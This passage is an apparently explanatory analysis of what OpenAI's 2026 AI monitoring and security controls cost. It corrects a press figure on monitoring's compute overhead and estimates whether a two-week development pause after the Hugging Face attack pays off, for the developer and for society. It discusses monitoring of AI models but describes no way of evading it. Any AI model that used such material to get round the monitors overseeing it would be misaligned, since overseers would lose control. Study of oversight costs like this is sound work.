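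OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of a cluster, which is too high. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use about a sixth of the computing (20 of every 120 units). Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice president who oversees safety, said the extra security for Astra might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard.

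After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences. Two idle weeks would cost about $101 million on the earlier example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, though a developer could reduce this by giving the machines other work. Each percentage point cut from the chance of a breach reduces the developer's expected loss by $5 million, so the pause would have to cut that chance by about 20 points to cover its cost to the developer, but only by about one point to cover it for society, whose expected loss falls by $105 million a point.
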